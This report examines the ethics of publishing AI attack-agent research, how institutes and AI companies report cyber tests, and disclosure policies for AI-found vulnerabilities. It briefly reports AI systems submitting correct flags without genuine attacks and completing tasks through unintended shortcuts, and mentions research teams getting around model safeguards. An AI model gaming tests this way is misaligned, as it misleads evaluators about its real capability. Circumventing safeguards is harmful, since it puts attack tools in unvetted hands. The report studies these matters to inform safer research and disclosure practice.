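For 2027, USENIX has kept the open-science appendix but made the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers will still assess ethics. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. Research on attack agents could fit either description. After dozens of papers, authors might call it established, even though each new model makes the agents more dangerous.

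### Does writing about harm reduce it?

Happe and Cito doubt that ethics rules will do much to prevent misuse, because authors can satisfy most of them with written statements. For example, a team might test its agent on known flaws in an isolated laboratory. The team needs no ethics review because the test has no human participants, and it has no new flaws to report. It writes a page on who might benefit and who might suffer, admits that criminals could misuse the agent, and puts the code online. The team has then met most of the requirements, even though an intruder can download the agent the same day.

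Their remedy is to require authors to state the conditions of release, tell defenders how to protect themselves against the agent, and consider how future models will change the risk.

The rules may still have more effect than this suggests. Requiring authors to list the harms they did not prevent gives reviewers a reason to object, and having to defend the decision to publish may change some teams' minds. The audit can't show whether this happens because most of its papers predate the 2026 rules. Only 37 per cent of the audited papers have the separate ethics section that USENIX and IEEE S&P required for 2026, and 7 per cent weigh harms against benefits and explain the decision to go ahead. Repeating the audit on papers written under the new rules would show whether ethics sections had improved, but not whether authors had changed their behaviour. The share of agents released without restrictions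 would be a better sign of that.

Peer review does not seem to have made much difference before the rules. In the audit, preprints discussed ethics more often than peer-reviewed papers did. They also released their agents or prompts more often: 68 per cent of preprints did so, against 40 per cent of peer-reviewed papers. With so few papers, these differences could be due to chance.

### Three studies, three decisions

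Studies that take misuse seriously can still reach very different decisions about release.

| Study | Released | Withheld | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (MobileCybench) | Test environments, probes, five flaws that are already public | Exploits, run logs, other flaws until a fix is out | Test another agent on the same apps |
| Heldt and colleagues (attack and repair) | Anonymised outcomes, analysis scripts | Private code, exploit instructions, patches, logs | Recalculate the published tables |
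| Fang and colleagues (GPT-4 agent) | Scores, description of the agent | Prompts | Build a similar agent and compare |

Zhang and colleagues released everything needed to run MobileCybench, including the probes, which reveal little about how to break the rules they check. They withhold agents' logs and exploits, which would show exactly how to break those rules. They also withhold paired versions of an app from before and after a fix, because anyone could compare the two to find the flaw.

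Withholding the exploits gives only limited protection, since an attacker can run a similar agent on the same apps. But the apps were already public, so the benchmark mainly saves an attacker the work of setting them up.

Zhang and colleagues say they weighed the risks as the teams behind Cybench and BountyBench had, and followed those teams' decision to release. That precedent would not be enough under USENIX Security's 2026 rules, with good reason: agents were much weaker when those benchmarks came out, so the same kind of release may now help attackers more.

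Heldt and colleagues had more to withhold because some of their programs contained unfixed flaws. They replaced the programs' names with labels such as "ENV-A" and withheld even the type of flaw in each. Readers can recalculate every average in the paper from the anonymised outcomes, but they can't judge whether an attack that scored 0.6 deserved that score, because the detailed scoring rules and test inputs are private. They also can't tell whether the team stopped collecting data when the results suited them, because no exact stopping rule is available.

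The team's second reason for secrecy is to prevent contamination. Heldt and colleagues call this a reproducibility dilemma, because the materials that let other people check a current result can spoil the test for future models.

Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and withheld their prompts because the company asked them to. They offered the prompts to other researchers on request. Without the prompts, readers could not tell how much of the agent's success came from the model and how much from the instructions. The company's request is also an awkward reason to withhold them, because OpenAI has an interest in how dangerous its product looks. In this case, both that interest and the security argument favoured withholding the prompts.

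### Reports from institutes and AI companies

AISI publishes its methods and results in some detail but keeps most of its test materials private. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview gives the number of attempts, the token limit, the average number of steps and the number of completed attacks. Its chart of progress through The Last Ones shows the range between each model's best and worst runs, and AISI notes in the caption that some older models had fewer runs at the highest budget. AISI also reports Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower and warns readers not to conclude too much from it.

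With these details, a reader can work out how uncertain a score is. The report contains no prompts or transcripts, so a reader can't check how the model completed a particular step or whether it used a shortcut.

AISI ends its report with advice to install updates, control access and keep good logs. This would count as general advice under the criteria in Happe and Cito's audit, because it also helps against human attackers. It is still right for the accounting office, since the agents in AISI's tests mostly succeed against networks that lack these basic protections.

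AI companies publish their own test results, often in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The detail varies by claim. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's score on recent browser flaws with a warning about the choice of flaws, so readers can interpret the score with some care. Its account of Astra breaking into a protected browser in tests led by experts is harder to use. To judge how worried to be, a defender would need to know how many attempts failed and how much the experts contributed.

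Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card. This ranks the two models without showing what the better one can break into, which matters more to a defender. Google DeepMind was more helpful when it disclosed that Gemini 3 Pro had completed some tasks through unintended shortcuts, because readers can decide whether to count those tasks as solved.

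Companies sometimes have good reasons to say less than AISI does. Their staff may be testing a model on live software with unfixed flaws, while The Last Ones is a simulation that nobody depends on. This justifies withholding the flaw and the exploit, but not the number of attempts, the budget or the amount of human help, which would rarely be useful to an attacker.

### What only selected people receive

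Companies share some of what they withhold from the public with people they have vetted. Usually they share access to a model, as in Project Glasswing, rather than the details of a test. Heldt and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for security work, and Zhang and colleagues had similar permission from Anthropic.

Vetting gives defenders a tool without giving it to everyone, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender. Happe and Cito note that this raises questions of fairness. A large technology company can easily show that it has software to protect, but the small firm that looks after the accounting office's computers may find it harder, even though its clients are among the easiest targets. Vetting also depends on the model's safeguards working against unvetted users, and the audit found nine research teams that had got around them.

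Some governments test AI systems themselves, so their officials can see results that the public can't. AISI, for example, is part of the British government and has published joint advice with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Such an institute can warn the people responsible for national defences without publishing a method of attack. The public can't tell from AISI's reports how much detail AISI shares this way.

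### The cost of keeping results private

When a team withholds its logs, outsiders can't find mistakes that the team has missed. Milner and colleagues needed the logs to discover that the AI systems in their tests had submitted some correct flags without carrying out a genuine attack. If a laboratory publishes a success rate of 60 per cent and keeps the logs private, readers don't know how many of the successes involved a genuine attack.

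Careful scoring can reduce the need for logs. In MobileCybench, the probes check the state of the app and its server, and ignore anything the attacking program reports about itself. Zhang and colleagues also ran a do-nothing attack on all 25 combinations of app and attacker, and no probe reported a success. They list the probes they changed after the scored runs and say that no change made it easier to succeed. Because the probes are public, other researchers can test these claims without seeing any exploits.

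A developer can misread its own evidence. Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation of its incidents after going back to the original logs. Only Anthropic and the people it gave access could have made that correction. Anthropic published it, but a company with less to gain from looking honest might not have.

Organisations that publish alarming results may profit from them. A company that announces that its model can break into a browser warns the public but also advertises the model to customers who want to test their own software. Sysdig, which reported the JadePuffer attack, has a similar interest. Academic researchers gain attention and citations from a striking result. But a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find it less dangerous.

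Independent evidence is more valuable when the source of a claim has an interest of this kind, though the interest doesn't make the claim false. Anthropic's estimate of how much of the GTG-1002 campaign AI carried out still rests on private conversations that outsiders can't check. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is much better supported, because Lee and Brumley measured it on known browser flaws with a public benchmark, and AISI found a similar jump in ability in its own tests of whole attacks.

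### Checking results without publishing everything

Reviewers can examine materials that the public never sees. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to submit, if possible, even the code that they cannot release, and shows it only to the reviewers assigned to the paper. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* suggests that authors instead provide partial, synthetic or redacted materials that still let reviewers judge the method. For example, a team could remove the exploits from its logs but keep the record of when each attempt succeeded. Reviewing such materials protects readers against some errors, but reviewers have many papers to read and may never run the code. Most results from AI companies and institutes don't go through a conference.

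Researchers can also give access on request. Heldt and colleagues invite others to apply for access to their test environments and promise to help them reproduce the whole study, subject to safeguards and the private reporting of flaws. But this lets researchers choose who checks their work, and they might turn down a critic for security reasons that nobody else can evaluate. It would be better for an independent body to hold the materials and decide on requests.

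A second institute could repeat the test. The computing cost is not a major obstacle for a range like The Last Ones, but getting access to the private range and the same version of the model is harder. The institutes should also agree in advance how many runs they need, because with only ten runs each, a replication could seem to fail by chance.

If the second institute uses its own tasks instead, it can test whether the result depends on the first institute's choice of tasks. But if the two results differ, the cause could be an error or a difference in the tasks' difficulty. Running the same model on both sets of tasks, with the same agent software and budget, would help to tell which.

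An outside investigator with the right to publish can check what repeating a test can't reveal, such as what staff knew and which runs they left out. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to this arrangement. The agreement still depends on Anthropic's consent, and a company with something to hide could refuse to make one.

Some material only needs to stay private for a while. Zhang and colleagues plan to add the remaining flaws to MobileCybench as fixes come out. An attack agent has no fix to wait for, but its developers could repeat the comparison with an ordinary coding agent each time a major new model appears, and release their agent once it no longer has a meaningful advantage. Other researchers could then check the original result, though perhaps only after the models in it were out of use.

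## What happens to unpatched vulnerabilities that tests uncover?

An agent that breaks into a practice server puts nobody else at risk, but if it finds a new flaw in software that people use, its testers have information that attackers could use against those people until someone fixes the flaw. Testers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Researchers developed this practice when skilled people found flaws a few at a time, but models now find them much faster than maintainers fix them.

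### From discovery to an installed fix

If a laboratory's agent finds a flaw in the bookkeeper's document reader, someone first has to reproduce it, because the agent may be wrong. The laboratory then sends the software's maintainer a private report with the steps to reproduce the flaw and a severity rating, usually from low to critical. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer if they disagree about the rating, unless there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

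The maker now has to write and test a fix before the deadline, which was 90 days under Anthropic's 2026 rules. The flaw also gets a public identifier, usually a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so the firm that looks after the office's computers can tell which update fixes it. If the fix comes out on day 60, Anthropic waits another 45 days and publishes the full technical details on day 105. An office that installs the update on day 75 is therefore patched 30 days before those details are public.

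The wait is longer if the flaw is in a component that the reader's maker took from another project. The component's maintainer may release a fix on day 60, but the office can't install it until the reader's maker ships an update, perhaps on day 80. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". If the component is open source, an attacker can study the fix during those 20 days.

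### Why researchers set deadlines

Security researchers were arguing about disclosure long before AI could find flaws. Supporters of full disclosure want to publish the details at once, because they think secrecy lets vendors delay fixes and keeps users from protecting themselves, for example by turning off the faulty program. Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that most users can do little without a patch, while attackers can use the details immediately.

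Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks can rise enormously after a flaw becomes public, which is a good reason to wait for a patch before publishing. But attackers had been using some of the flaws in their study for months before they became public, and secrecy did not protect those victims. The case for full disclosure is therefore strongest when attacks have already begun.

A deadline gives the maker time to fix a flaw but prevents it from delaying publication indefinitely. It works only if researchers are willing to publish an unfixed flaw. Google did so in 2015, and Microsoft, whose software was affected, accused it of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew. Makers did learn to meet the deadline. When Project Zero announced its rules for 2020, it said makers were fixing, within 90 days, 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine. That figure doesn't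 show how many they would have fixed in time without a deadline.

### Three current policies

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) sets out Project Zero's new rule, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains the company's changes. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline.

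| | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| If a fix comes early | Full details about 30 days after the fix | Usually publishes only with the maker's consent | Publishes on the deadline anyway |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | May publish without consent | Follows a separate Google policy |
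| Main exceptions | 14 more days for a maker close to a fix, longer for infrastructure and technical standards | May publish without consent if the maker is unresponsive or the law requires it | Earlier if the maker asks, rarely later for hardware |

Project Zero's rule covers only that team's reports, not every flaw that a Google model finds. Language models have also changed the team's work. Silvanovich reports several flaws a week in software where the team used to find a few a year. If "several" and "a few" both mean about three, that is a fiftyfold rise.

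The new rule also ends negotiations over whether a flaw counts as fixed, because the details come out on the same day either way. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a maker released a patch on day 47, the details came out on day 77, so the team had to decide whether the patch was good enough.

OpenAI's approach avoids exposing users just because a deadline has passed, but it gives a slow vendor less reason to hurry. Users also can't predict when they will learn about a flaw. The company expects its policy to change substantially as AI automates more security research.

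### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws.

The claim about severity rested partly on extrapolation. Outside experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. That is good agreement, but Anthropic sends its most severe findings for review first, so the sample may not represent the rest.

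Anthropic named a few patched flaws. One, 27 years old, let a remote attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 17 years old, gave an attacker complete control of certain servers running FreeBSD, a related system. Anthropic also described a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which it thought would be hard to exploit. It withheld the details of its browser exploits because the flaws were still unpatched, and did not name the virtual machine software in which the model had found a flaw. Carlini and colleagues say the exploits they could describe were the simplest ones, so readers had to take the most alarming claims on trust.

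To let people check some of these claims later, Anthropic published hashes of its private reports and exploits. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a different file that produces the same string. Once a fix is out, Anthropic can publish the file, and anyone can calculate its hash to confirm that it is the one Anthropic had in April.

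A hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, and until Anthropic releases the hashed file, readers can't tell whether it is empty. The April account also included hashes for little more than a dozen documents, too few to support the claim of thousands.

Anthropic has since opened a public ledger with 7,349 entries. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each new hash covers the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the program that demonstrates it. Withdrawn entries keep their hashes, which makes it harder for the company to hide its mistakes. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash appeared online, so an outsider needs a saved copy of the ledger to prove the date.

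The ledger helps only if the company eventually publishes the files. In June 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, pointed out that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline unpublished and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that serious flaws were still unpublished after their deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and said it would then publish the reports under the policy that starts in January.

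### More reports than repairs

Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its models up to 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
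| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the 5,087 reported flaws. The final share will be higher because many reports were recent, but users may not have installed a patch even after it is in the project's code. The 12 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 97.7 per cent of flaws that makers once fixed within Project Zero's deadline, because Project Zero sent far fewer reports.

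Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report. Its search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. People then had to check each one.

The firms judged 5.8 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be false. The findings they confirmed include flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers will probably never fix. If reports sent without outside review are false at the same rate, maintainers have received nearly 190 false reports. Anthropic also sent many reports that duplicated its own earlier findings, and it lowered its totals in November after discovering this.

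Suppose a volunteer maintainer can fix two flaws a week but receives five. The backlog grows by three a week, and each new flaw has to wait behind it. After about nine weeks, the wait is too long for her to fix new flaws within a 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, this happens after three weeks. The shorter deadline helps if she was leaving reports unread, but not if she was already working as fast as she could.

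ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that maintainers are "just going to burn out and give up". It also cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

Academic studies add far fewer flaws to the queue. The MobileCybench study by Zhang and colleagues found only 23 new ones, few enough for a research team to follow up one by one, which would be much harder with thousands. Even so, maintainers had not confirmed 11 of the 23 when the team published, either because some were mistakes or because nobody had dealt with them yet.

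### How a fix reveals the flaw

A patch reveals the flaw it fixes. If the new version of the document reader checks the length of a field and the old version doesn't, an attacker who compares them learns where to look for the flaw. Leaving the flaw out of the release notes doesn't prevent this, because a determined attacker can still examine the changed code.

Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, tried to write an exploit for each and succeeded more than half the time. One of the more complex exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Anthropic published accounts of two of these exploits because the flaws they used had been patched for over a year.

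Suppose the reader's maker releases a patch on day 60. The accounting office installs updates once a month, so it may remain exposed until day 90. An intruder who needs five weeks to write an exploit from the patch would finish too late to use it against the office. If she needs only one day, she could have up to 29 days to attack, even if the laboratory keeps the technical details private.

For this reason, Silvanovich no longer sees a point in waiting 30 days after the patch. She treats immediate exploitation as a "reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Anthropic still plans to wait, and its own test gives some support for that. Even Mythos Preview failed on many of the flaws it selected, so a detailed explanation could help attackers with weaker models. But the office gains much more from installing the patch on the first day than from another month of secrecy.

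### Would shorter deadlines help?

The 90-day deadline is also based on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic reports that different parties now find the same flaws more often, though it gives no rate. If an attacker had a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw each week, the risk over 90 days would be 12 per cent. At 5 per cent a week, it would be 48 per cent. Cutting the period to 30 days would reduce that to 20 per cent.

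A 30-day disclosure deadline reduces users' exposure only if a fix is ready by day 30. If the fix takes 60 days, attackers have a month to exploit the published flaw before users can patch it. A shorter deadline therefore protects users mainly by getting companies to fix flaws faster, and the case for it is strongest when a company has the staff to do so.

Companies that receive many of Project Zero's reports raised a similar objection. They also warned that a strict deadline could push them to fix the vulnerabilities it reports ahead of more serious ones, and that makers with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero is lowering its deadline in stages to give them time to prepare. That seems more sensible than an immediate cut, although it leaves users exposed for longer to attackers who find the same vulnerabilities.

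Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a minor one. But a severe flaw does more damage if they find it, so an overloaded maintainer should fix it first, and Anthropic's two deadlines encourage that. The difference matters less for Project Zero, which reports only flaws with a substantial effect on security.

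Reports can also include a proposed patch, as Anthropic's do where possible. This saves the maintainer some writing, but she still has to check that the patch fixes the flaw and doesn't break anything else, because Heldt and colleagues found that an agent's own assurance of this is unreliable. A patch is more useful if the laboratory has already done those checks.

Anthropic also agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project. That prevents a flood of email, but an attacker with a similar model may find the unpatched flaws while the reports wait in Anthropic's queue.

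Early access to a model, as in Project Glasswing, lets software makers start fixing vulnerabilities without waiting for an outside report. The project includes about 50 large companies and organisations that run critical infrastructure, according to Quartz (2026). Lawmakers and others objected that restrictions on sharing the findings could disadvantage smaller organisations. US Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop a participant from warning others about urgent risks, and Anthropic changed its policy amid this pressure.

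Maintainers of important open-source projects can apply to Anthropic for free scans of their code. The findings go directly to the maintainer without human review, and Anthropic exempts them from the new deadlines. This gives volunteers some of the early warning that large companies get, but they have to weed out the false positives themselves.
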